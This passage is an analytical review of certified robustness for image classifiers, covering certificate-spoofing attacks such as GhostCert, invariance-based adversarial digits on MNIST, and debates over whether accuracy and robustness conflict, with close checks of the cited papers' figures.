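A stricter version of the attack makes the same change to all three colours, so it can only lighten or darken pixels. When the smoothed classifier did not abstain, this version succeeded 98.5% of the time, and the version that changes each colour separately always succeeded. The table compares the average certified radii that Ghiasi and colleagues measured.

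| Dataset | σ | Unmodified images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average than natural ones. This is true on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. The ImageNet attack tried only ten target classes to save computation, and a search over all the wrong classes might have found larger radii.

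A small certified radius is an unreliable sign that an image has been attacked. Cullen and colleagues say that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certificates, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical support. On CIFAR-10, attacked images have larger radii on average than natural ones. On ImageNet with σ = 1, attacked images have smaller radii on average, but the standard deviations are 0.32 for attacked images and 0.52 for natural ones. The two groups overlap so much that any cut-off would either admit many attacked images or reject many natural ones.

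SmoothAdv, a stronger training method, did not prevent spoofing. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, it raised the average certified radius of natural images to 0.60, but attacked images still averaged 0.65. Ghiasi and colleagues show examples of their altered images, including a black swan that the classifier labels as a hook, but they do not report testing whether people notice the changes.

### Spoofing interval-bound certificates

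Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP networks on CIFAR-10. They replaced the loss over noisy copies with the networks' training loss, which is low when the bounds guarantee the target class. Each percentage below is 100% minus the error rate they report, averaged over eight or nine networks.

| L-infinity radius | Networks | Natural images, correct and certified | Attacked images, wrong and certified |
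|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Small | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| 2/255 | Large | 46.1 | 50.2 |
| 8/255 | Small | 27.9 | 33.1 |
| 8/255 | Large | 28.8 | 32.7 |

In all four groups, the networks certified wrong answers on attacked images more often than right answers on natural ones. The paper's text gives the share of attacked images with certificates as "roughly 15%" for a radius of 2/255, but its table implies 46% to 50%.

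The percentages may also slightly overstate the attack's success. Under the paper's definition, an image counts as a success if the network misclassifies and certifies it after the attack, even if the network did so before the attack.

Attacks that aim only to change the label are much less effective. When Ghiasi and colleagues used an ordinary classification loss, the attack's failure rates rose by roughly half. The same increase applied to the averages in the table would reduce the share of spoofed certificates to about 19–25% at a radius of 2/255 and to almost nothing at 8/255.

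### GhostCert and smaller changes

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) presents GhostCert, an attack meant to spoof certificates with smaller changes. It limits the L2 size of the change and confines it to the parts of the image that most influence the classifier.

1. Compute a saliency map, which marks the areas with the most influence on the classifier's answer.
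2. Divide the image into segments along natural outlines, using a general-purpose segmentation model.
3. Select the five segments that best match the saliency map.
4. Add noise to many copies of the image and use gradient steps to find one change that makes the network misclassify them. Only pixels inside the selected segments can change, and the L2 size cannot exceed the budget.

The budgets ranged from 2 to 10. On a 224 by 224 photograph, an L2 change of 4 shifts each value by about 2.6 brightness steps if it is spread evenly over the whole image, or about 5.3 steps if it is spread evenly over a quarter of it.

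Vo and colleagues tested the attack on three ImageNet defences based on randomized smoothing. One used a single ResNet-50 network, and another used an ensemble of three. The third, DensePure, removes the added noise with a diffusion model before a vision transformer classifies the image. For each defence and noise level, they attacked 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly. The attacker had full access to the model and knew σ.

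Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded almost 100% of the time when any wrong class counted, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for one chosen class, GhostCert succeeded over 80% of the time and the Shadow Attack just over 20%. Success was lower at higher noise levels. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the budget, while the Shadow Attack stayed between 30% and 65%.

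In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert changed the image by 4 and obtained a radius of 1.23 for the wrong class, while the Shadow Attack changed it by 13.3 and obtained 1.14. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per certificate, which limits the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If the example used that noise level, the classifier mislabeled every noisy copy of the GhostCert image.

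On average, the spoofed radii for the single network were close to or above those of the original images. The same was true for the ensemble at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 1 its spoofed radii were smaller than the originals. Against DensePure, GhostCert's radii were similar to or slightly smaller than the Shadow Attack's. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

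The success rates that Vo and colleagues report for attacks without a chosen class may overstate how often the attacks spoofed a certificate. They count every image that the classifier no longer certifies as its original class, including images on which it abstains. An abstention may disrupt a system, but it is not a spoofed certificate. Vo and colleagues do not report how many abstentions these attacks caused, but in the tests with a chosen class, the single network with σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of images at a budget of 2. The success rates for a chosen class avoid this problem because they count only certificates for that class.

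A smaller test on 20 images shows how much harder it is to get a certificate for a chosen class. It used the ensemble with σ = 0.5 and compared the selected segments with a random half of the pixels.

| Attack | Budget | Selected segments | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer or abstention | 2 | 35% | 33% |
| Any wrong answer or abstention | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Certificate for a chosen class | 2 | 0% | 0% |
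| Certificate for a chosen class | 10 | 30% | 5% |

Choosing the segments made almost no difference when any wrong answer or abstention counted as a success. It may help when the attack targets a specific class, but with only 20 images, 30% is six images and 5% is one.

The user study by Vo and colleagues did not test their claim that the changes are imperceptible, because it did not compare the altered images with unmodified photographs. Participants saw pairs of images, one altered by GhostCert and one by the Shadow Attack, and chose the more natural one. They preferred GhostCert's image 74% of the time at a budget of 2 and between 58% and 69% of the time at larger budgets. When Fazlija and colleagues compared images altered by six other attacks with unmodified photographs, people could tell the difference for all six.

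### Certificates that guide an attacker

Certificates can also help an attacker find smaller changes that fool the classifier. No image within the certified radius will change the classifier's answer, so the attacker doesn't need to search there. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that uses this information in two stages.

In the first stage, the attacker computes a certificate at the current image and takes a step slightly longer than the certified radius, in the direction that most reduces the winning class's lead. The attacker repeats this until the label changes. In the second stage, the attacker computes a certificate for the wrong label and moves back towards the original image by slightly less than the certified radius. Each of these steps makes the perturbation smaller, and the certificate guarantees that the label stays wrong.

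Suppose the original image has a certified radius of 0.6 and, in a given direction, the label changes at a distance of 1.0. The attacker can skip images closer than 0.6. If a later step lands at 1.2, where the certified radius for the wrong label is 0.1, the attacker can move straight back to just above 1.1.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues tested this on smoothed classifiers and compared it with PGD and other attacks. The median L2 sizes below include only successful attacks.

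| Dataset | σ | Success, using certificates | Success, PGD | Median size, using certificates | Median size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

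On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new attack found changes that were 7% to 15% smaller at nearly the same success rate. On ImageNet, the difference in size is much larger, but so is the difference in success rate. The new attack may have succeeded mainly on images that were easy to fool, which would lower its median change size. It was also much faster on ImageNet, taking about 5 seconds per image compared with about 50 for PGD.

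The attack counts as successful only if the altered image receives a certificate of its own. That certificate is likely to be small because the attack's second stage moves the image back towards the decision boundary. The Shadow Attack and GhostCert instead make a larger change to the image to obtain a larger certificate.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. The system would have to release only the predicted label, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius, and the attack still outperformed the others when it used an estimate of σ. This would make an attack harder for an outsider, who would first have to build a substitute model, but an attacker who already has the model could still compute the certificates directly.

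### The defenders' reply

None of these attacks disproves a certificate, as Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues both state explicitly. Defenders of certification can also point out that the proof never guaranteed a correct answer.

Mangal and colleagues describe what certification guarantees at two stages. Before deployment, researchers measure certified accuracy on labelled images. If images of different classes are far enough apart, no attacker who stays within the certified radius can reduce accuracy below this figure. Spoofed certificates do not affect this guarantee, because creating them requires changing an image by more than that radius.

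After deployment, the system can check each incoming image and return a label only if it can certify the image at a chosen radius ε. Mangal and colleagues state as a theorem that an image passing this check "is not an adversarial example". The proof assumes that the attacker changed the original image by at most ε. The original then lies inside the certified ball of the incoming image, so the classifier gives both the same label.

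In the GhostCert example, a system with ε = 1 would accept the altered image, whose certified radius is 1.23, and return the wrong label. This is consistent with the theorem because the attacker moved the image by 4. But the system cannot measure that distance because it never receives the original. Even if the attacker stayed within ε, the label shared by the original and altered images could be wrong, because the classifier may already have misclassified the original.

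Cullen and colleagues argue in *Position* that words such as "guarantee" and "certified defence" hide these conditions from users, who may then neglect other protections. They call the result "security theater". To the objection that partial protection is still better than none, they answer that a false sense of security could cancel the benefit. Even if certificates are currently meant for technical users, they argue, those users also need to understand the limits, and other people will rely on the systems they build.

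Their argument about users is plausible, but they do not measure what users believe. They point to studies of how people understand privacy guarantees and call for similar work on certificates. Researchers, at least, clearly do use loose wording. Even Ghiasi and colleagues introduce certificates as "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated", which their own attack shows to be too strong.

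The defenders are right about the mathematics, and certified accuracy is still a valid measure of accuracy against attackers who stay within the radius. But the critics have the better case about certificates shown with individual predictions. An accurate label for such a certificate would read, "If nobody has changed this image by more than ε, the classifier would have given the original the same answer."

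## Digits that change class inside the certified ball

Mangal and colleagues guarantee that no attacker within the certified radius can reduce accuracy below the certified figure, but only if images of different classes are far enough apart. If someone can turn a three into a five without leaving the certified ball, this condition fails, and the classifier must still label the image a three.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define this failure alongside the usual one. Let O(x) be the true label of an image x, with a special value ⊥ for images that people cannot assign to any class. Start from an image that the classifier F labels correctly, so that F(x) = O(x). An altered image x* within distance ε of x is

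- a sensitivity-based adversarial example if F(x*) ≠ F(x);
- an invariance-based adversarial example if F(x*) = F(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.

The first definition omits O(x*) because it assumes that no change of size ε or less alters the true label. If the assumption holds, invariance-based examples exist only at distances greater than ε. If it fails, the definition can count a correct answer as an error, such as when a classifier switches from "three" to "five" on a digit that has become a five.

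### Where the idea came from

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based examples with no limit on the size of the change. They trained an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards to recover the image exactly. The network's answer depends on only one of these numbers per class.

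"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" combined the class scores from one image with the outputs not used for classification from another, then ran an invertible network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. The network's error rate was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard network. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152.

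Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the class but not for using all the evidence.

An attack on the network's final answer is trivial if the perturbation can be any size. For example, an attacker who wants an image wrongly classified as a three can pick any eight that the network already mistakes for a three. Tramèr and colleagues therefore limited the perturbation's size to ε, which also makes the definition apply directly to certified balls.

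### What a radius of 0.4 allows

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every test image into the uniform grey image from the earlier example, so no classifier can have certificates of that radius for images of two different classes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that no classifier can do better than random guessing against this attacker.

When the radius is slightly below 0.5, a network can be certified at two different MNIST digits. Ink has pixel values near 1 and background has values near 0, so the two images almost always have a pixel where they differ by nearly the full range, and their balls of radius 0.4 do not overlap. But the balls are still large enough to contain images that people read as a different digit from the one at the center.

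The table shows the pixel values that result when an attacker moves every pixel of a digit as far as possible towards a digit of another class.

| Pixel | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink in both digits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ink only in the original | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ink only in the target | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Background in both digits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.5, the image is halfway between the two digits. At 0.4, the original's ink is still brighter than the target's, but only by 0.2. Turning a one into a seven is easier than this suggests, because the attacker mainly has to add a bar and erase little. At a brightness of 0.4, the bar is easy to see against the black background. The attacker can also dim the stem to 0.6 so that the bar doesn't look much fainter than the stem.

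A simple classifier shows how a network can be robust at this radius and still miss the bar. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work by Tramèr and colleagues, describes a classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. Almost no change smaller than 0.5 affects it. But it rounds a bar of brightness 0.4 down to background, so it classifies the image as if the bar weren't there.

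Large L2 radii have a similar limit. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no defence can credibly claim robustness beyond that. The limit is lower for certificates because two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap. If two digits with different labels are less than 9 apart and have equal certified radii, each radius must be below 4.5.

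### Searching for digits that change class

Tramèr and colleagues built an automated search for small changes that alter the true label. The search does not use the classifier under attack, so they could test the same altered digits on every network. The L0 version, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible, works as follows.

1. Take the training digits of every other class and make copies that are rotated by up to 20°, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. These changes should not affect how people read the digit.
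2. Find the copy that differs from the original in the fewest pixels.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every combination of clusters to the original. Use an image generator trained on digits to score how plausible each result is as a member of its class, and select a candidate by this score.

In one example, the original, an eight, differed from the closest copy, a three, in three clusters of pixels, which gave eight combinations. Changing only one cluster was enough to make the eight look like a three. Removing unnecessary changes in this way halved the number of altered pixels on average. Successful examples changed a mean of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

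The L-infinity version is simpler. It picks a suitable target class, such as a seven or a four for a one, finds a well-aligned digit of that class, and moves each pixel towards it by at most ε. Tramèr and colleagues say this version is less effective and could be improved.

One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the size limit, until they seemed to belong to a different class.

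### How people labelled the altered digits

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified and half altered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same label and that label differed from the original. They tested 100 automatically generated examples for each setting.

| Alteration | Made by | Success rate |
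|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| L0 | Search | 55% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Search | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Search | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

All participants agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Careless labelling therefore cannot explain the success rates.

The rates may still be somewhat too high. For the L0 search, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without agreement, which total 107. The text of the 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48, 34 and 18, which total 100, but its table also gives 55%. For the L-infinity search at 0.3, the 2019 text gives 14 successes, but the table gives 21%.

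Both versions later sort the images by the most common label, without requiring 70% agreement. The tables probably use this looser rule. If so, the success rates under the 70% rule were 48% for L0 and 14% for L-infinity at 0.3, and the rates at 0.4 may also be lower than the table shows.

### The certified network

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP, a method from Zhang and colleagues that combines interval and linear bounds. The network has a certified accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST for L-infinity changes of up to 0.4, which is close to the best that could be proved about such a network by the usual measure. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their three networks of this kind with 200 steps of PGD, also with changes of up to 0.4, accuracy against the dataset labels was still about 90%.

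On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, the network gave the original dataset label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

We can learn almost nothing about the particular network from these figures. People changed their label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones. A classifier that always repeated the original label would therefore agree with them on 63% and 12%, the same scores as the certified network.

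No training method could have avoided this result while keeping the certificates. Suppose F is correct and certified at x, and the certified ball contains an image x* with a different true label. Then

F(x*) = F(x) = O(x) ≠ O(x*),

so F must be wrong at x*. The attacker does not need to find a weakness in the network, because the mistake follows from the radius that the designers chose. Tramèr and colleagues call their result a break of the defence, while accepting that the proof is correct. It refutes the claim that the network is at least 87% accurate under every change of up to 0.4, if accuracy means agreement with people.

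A classifier that agreed with people on every image would change its answer whenever the true label changed, so it could not be certified at any digit whose ball contains such a change. On the handmade sample, its certified accuracy would be at most 12% at radius 0.4 and 74% at radius 0.3. Zhang and colleagues reached about 87% and 93%, respectively, on the full test set. At these radii, a network can apparently achieve the best benchmark scores only by disagreeing with people about some images in the certified balls.

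Fifty images are enough to support this conclusion at 0.4, but not to measure the effect precisely. An agreement rate of 12% is six images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 24%. At 0.3, the rate of 26% is 13 images, with an interval of about 16% to 40%. The small difference between the handmade and automated results at 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

One convincing handmade image in the ball is good evidence that a label-changing image exists, but a failed attempt to make one is weak evidence that none does, because someone else might have found a better alteration. The gap between 37% and 88% at radius 0.4 shows how much the search method matters. Apart from sampling error and doubts about the labelling rule, 88% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

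The sample does not show how common label-changing images are within the ball, since the researcher chose each alteration deliberately. Random noise of the same size would hardly ever produce the bar of a seven. The results also apply only to MNIST, where researchers had certified unusually large radii.

### Networks without certificates

An uncertified network does not have to fail in this way, because nothing guarantees that it keeps the same answer throughout the ball. Comparison with such networks is therefore more informative about how training affects them. Tramèr and colleagues tested an undefended network and five defended ones. Two of the five were adversarially trained with PGD. A third uses a sparse Fourier transform to filter out changes to a few pixels. ABS (analysis by synthesis) compares each image with a generative model of each digit, and Binary-ABS does the same after rounding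 the pixels to 0 or 1.

The first two columns of figures show how often each network kept the right label under ordinary attacks, which changed up to 25 pixels (L0) or every pixel by up to 0.3 (L-infinity). The last three show how often its label matched the one people gave to automatically generated examples whose true label had changed. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Ordinary L0 attack | Ordinary L-infinity attack, 0.3 | Label changed, L0 | Label changed, L-infinity 0.3 | Label changed, L-infinity 0.4 |
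|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 0 | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Sparse Fourier | 45 | 8 | 38 | 19* | 27* |
| Binary-ABS | 63 | 77 | 47 | 0 | 8 |
| ABS | 43 | 8 | 58 | 14 | 18 |
| PGD, L-infinity 0.3 | 0 | 92 | 56* | 0 | 16* |
| PGD, L2 2 | 40 | 1 | 27* | 5* | 19* |

An asterisk marks changes outside the threat model the defence was built for. Tramèr and colleagues do not count these results as attacks on the defence. For example, the L-infinity PGD network was trained for changes of up to 0.3, so its 16% at 0.4 does not contradict any claim about its robustness.

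The two networks that best resisted ordinary L-infinity attacks at 0.3 missed every label change at that size. Binary-ABS kept 60% accuracy under an ordinary attack at 0.4 but gave the human label for only 8% of the digits whose label had changed. A network can also miss label changes without being robust. The L2 PGD network kept only 1% accuracy under the ordinary L-infinity attack and still missed nearly all the label changes at 0.3.

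Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 for every network because the table includes only alterations that changed people's labels, and among those, larger alterations are more likely to change the network's answer too.

The percentages at 0.3 come from only about 21 images, so 5% is one image and 33% is seven. The undefended network's advantage also depends on which undefended network the researchers use. In the 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues, it agreed with people on 54% of the L0 examples and none of the L-infinity ones. ABS and the L-infinity PGD network both agreed with people slightly more often on the L0 examples.

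A second experiment avoids this problem by using the same architecture and varying only the size of the changes in adversarial training. As the L-infinity size rose from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend for L0 examples when they trained networks against larger L1 changes (the L1 norm sums the absolute changes to all pixels).

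The loss of sensitivity also extended beyond the perturbation size used in training, where the networks had little protection. A network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended network at classifying digits whose true label had been changed by perturbations of 0.3 or more. No certificate required these networks' predictions to stay constant, so this is better evidence that robust training itself makes networks less sensitive to meaningful changes.

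All six networks in the table scored 99% on unmodified digits, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so a network can do well with features that would fail on a wider range of handwriting. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. It should be a poor way to recognise an eight in general, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive and remains so under changes of 0.4.

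They tried to discourage such features by slightly rotating and shifting each digit before adding the adversarial noise. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. Training against large noise also became harder, as expected if the easy features no longer worked. But networks trained this way against large noise still did worse than an undefended network.

Another option is to train on the label-changing digits, using their new labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) tried this on MNIST, both during and after ordinary adversarial training. It again found a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness that depended on the training procedure. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) reports a similar side effect on graph problems, where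 an exact algorithm supplies the right answers without human labeling. Training the networks to ignore irrelevant changes made them less likely to change their answers needlessly, but also made them miss changes that should have altered the answer.

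## Why no single radius fits every input

A smaller certified radius includes fewer changes that alter an image's class, but it also covers fewer of the harmless changes that a certificate is supposed to protect against. For example, fewer handmade digits change class at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 than at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no radius avoids both problems as long as pixel distance doesn't match people's judgments about which images are alike.

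### The smallest change that alters the label

For an image x with true label y, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label:

ε*(x) = min ‖Δ‖ such that O(x + Δ) is a class other than y.

Images that people cannot assign to any class do not count.

If the smallest L-infinity change that alters the true label of a handwritten 1 is adding the bar of a 7 at a brightness of 0.4, then ε*(x) is 0.4 for that image. Dimming all the ink from a brightness of 1 to 0.5 is a larger change, of size 0.5, but people still read the digit as a 1.

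If the certified radius is 0.3, the certificate does not cover the dimmed image of a 1, and the classifier may get it wrong. If the radius is 0.5, the certificate covers that image but also the image of a 7, which the classifier must then label a 1. A radius of 0.45 has both problems because it includes the 7 but not the dimmed 1.

The dilemma arises because the seven is closer to the original than the dimmed one is. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for every image x, every image with the same true label is closer to x than every image with a different one. With an aligned distance, a designer could in principle choose a radius for each image that includes its whole class and nothing else.

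### An aligned distance would already solve the task

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a distance could use it to classify images perfectly.

1. Keep one labelled example of each class.
2. Measure the distance from a new image x to each example.
3. Return the label of the nearest example.

One of the examples has the same true label as x. By the definition of alignment, that example is closer to x than any of the others, so the answer is always right. For digits, ten stored images would be enough.

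Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance. The distance between two images is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

A designer therefore cannot start from an aligned distance to build a robust classifier, because the distance would already contain the solution. The proof does not rule out distances that are imperfectly aligned but still better than pixel norms, such as the learned perceptual distance LPIPS.

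In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how far pixel distances are from this ideal. The table shows their L2 results. The distances are between training images, and the last column gives the share of test images whose nearest training image has the same label.

| Dataset | Closest pair with different labels | Farthest pair with the same label | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
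|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4 | 16.2 | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 51.7 | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 52.5 | 17.6% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs, ten classes) | 15.3 | 145.0 | 28.0% |

An aligned distance would reach 100% accuracy with one example per class. On CIFAR-10, pixel distance reaches only 35.5% with the whole training set, compared with 10% for guessing. The L-infinity norm does worse, with 78.9% on MNIST and 18.2% on CIFAR-10. The distance of zero for CIFAR-100 means that two identical images have different labels. However, Park and colleagues also list a smallest L-infinity distance of 0.067 for that dataset, which cannot be right if the images are identical.

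Pixel distance works well for finding similar digits, but it can be larger between two images of the same digit than between images of different digits. Moving a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall one pixel sideways completely changes 40 pixels, an L2 distance of 6.3. The two closest training digits with different labels are only 2.4 apart.

Mangal and colleagues defend Lp norms from a similar premise. They argue that nobody can specify similarity of meaning formally enough to certify it, and that if a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once. They conclude that researchers should certify what they can specify, while Tramèr and colleagues conclude that pursuing Lp robustness may be futile as a way to achieve robustness against arbitrary attacks. The two conclusions are compatible if an Lp certificate is only a minimum requirement, but then the radius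 has to stay below ε*(x).

### How an over-robust classifier passes the test

A classifier is over-robust at an image if its prediction stays the same beyond ε*(x). Tramèr and colleagues explain why such a classifier can still score well on test data, even though it ignores real differences between classes.

A classifier certified at too large a radius must first be able to fit the training data, which is possible if the dataset contains few of the images at which the true label changes. MNIST digits are so uniform that even an infinitely large dataset made in the same way might not include a 1 with a faint bar.

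It must also do well on new images. For that, the dataset needs a feature that predicts the label, survives large changes and is nevertheless not what people go by. Tramèr and colleagues build a simple model with such a feature. Each input contains two numbers:

- x₁ is either +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label.
- x₂ is either +1 or −1, and has almost nothing to do with the true label. In the world at large, its sign might match the label 50.5% of the time.

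People assembling a dataset tend to leave out unusual examples. In the model, this cleaning makes x₂ match the label far more often, for example 99% of the time. The table compares a classifier that uses only x₁ with one that uses only x₂. The attacker can change each number by up to 0.99.

| Measure | Uses only x₁ | Uses only x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the cleaned dataset, no attack | 100% | 99% |
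| Accuracy under attack, judged by the original labels | 0% | 99% |
| Accuracy under attack, judged by the true labels | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy in the world at large, no attack | 100% | 50.5% |

A perturbation of size 0.99 cannot change the sign of x₂, so it never changes the second classifier's answer. But an attacker can change the input (0.5, 1) to (−0.1, 1), which makes the true label negative while the second classifier still answers "positive". The first classifier correctly changes its answer to "negative", but the usual benchmark counts this as an error. At a radius of 0.99, the second classifier's certified accuracy is therefore 99 percentage points higher than the first's, even though its answer does not change when the true label does.

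The full model also has many weak features and a small share of wrong dataset labels. Tramèr and colleagues use these to argue that the most accurate classifier for the same data is vulnerable to tiny changes. This part of the argument does not hold as written. The labelling errors are random, so x₁ still contains all the information that an input gives about its label. The most accurate classifier therefore uses x₁ alone, and tiny changes cannot fool it. The result about x₂ does not depend on this step.

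### Removing the misleading feature

If designers know that x₂ is irrelevant, they can use data augmentation, adding copies of the training examples in which x₂ has a random sign. A classifier that relies on x₂ gets half of these copies wrong, so training pushes it towards x₁.

Tramèr and colleagues applied the same idea when training on rotated and shifted MNIST digits. For each training image, they drew ten random movements, ran 40 steps of PGD on each moved copy, and trained the network on the most damaging result. To test a network, they tried every movement in a fixed set and ran 100 steps of PGD on each resulting image.

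Training with noise of 0.25 or more failed unless it started at 0.2 and increased the noise by 0.05 every five epochs (passes through the training data). Even then, augmentation only partly restored the networks' agreement with people on the altered digits.

One likely reason is that rotation and shifting remove only some of the misleading features. The number of bright pixels, for example, hardly changes when a digit moves. To remove this feature, someone would have to think of it and then vary the stroke thickness. The irrelevant feature is known in advance in the two-number model, but finding all such features in real images is much of the problem.

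### The case that accuracy and robustness are compatible

The best reply to Tramèr and colleagues starts from measurements of real datasets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a dataset r-separated if any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. Balls of radius less than r around two such images cannot overlap, so both images can be certified at that radius.

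The table gives L-infinity distances measured on four datasets. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The last column is half the distance in the third column.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | r for the training images |
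|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, r is 1.5 to 18 times the usual attack size.

Yang and colleagues then prove that an r-separated set of classes has a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. This classifier assigns an image to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves an image by s, the altered image is at most s from its own class and at least 2r − s from any other, so the classification stays correct as long as s is less than r. On CIFAR-10, r is about 27/255, more than three times the usual attack size of 8/255.

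One study attributes the loss of accuracy in robust networks to training methods. In its tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 99.8% accuracy on training images but 83.5% on test images. Under attack, the gap was 50 percentage points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed these gaps. It also raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% with one training method, TRADES, but not with adversarial training.

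Mangal and colleagues extend the argument to certificates, citing a result by Leino (2023) that for separated classes there is also a function whose Lipschitz bound gives the exact distance to the decision boundary at every data point. A single check requiring little computation would then certify each image at its full radius. They acknowledge that the function's existence does not make it easy to learn, and that approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone would.

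Park and colleagues object that separation is not enough. They show that nearest-neighbour classification is perfect if classes are also compact, meaning that any two images in the same class are closer together than any two from different classes. Pixel distances in real datasets fall far short of this condition, and Park and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is inherent in the images.

Their measurements do not support that conclusion. A classifier with only the training images to compare against makes many mistakes, but the theorem assumes knowledge of every image in each class. A network can also learn a better boundary than nearest-neighbour comparison in pixels. Park and colleagues' own network had 91.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% under a PGD attack of 8/255, compared with 83.8% and 49.2% for ordinary adversarial training. Their network had no certificate, but the result suggests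 that better training can reduce at least part of the trade-off.

### From separated images to separated labels

Yang and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it concerns distances between images in a dataset. The smallest label-changing distance, ε*(x), depends on every image that people could label, including those that nobody would photograph or write. If someone gradually brightens the bar that turns a one into a seven, people will eventually read it as a seven, perhaps after a stretch where they cannot decide. A dataset can be well separated simply because it leaves out these intermediate images.

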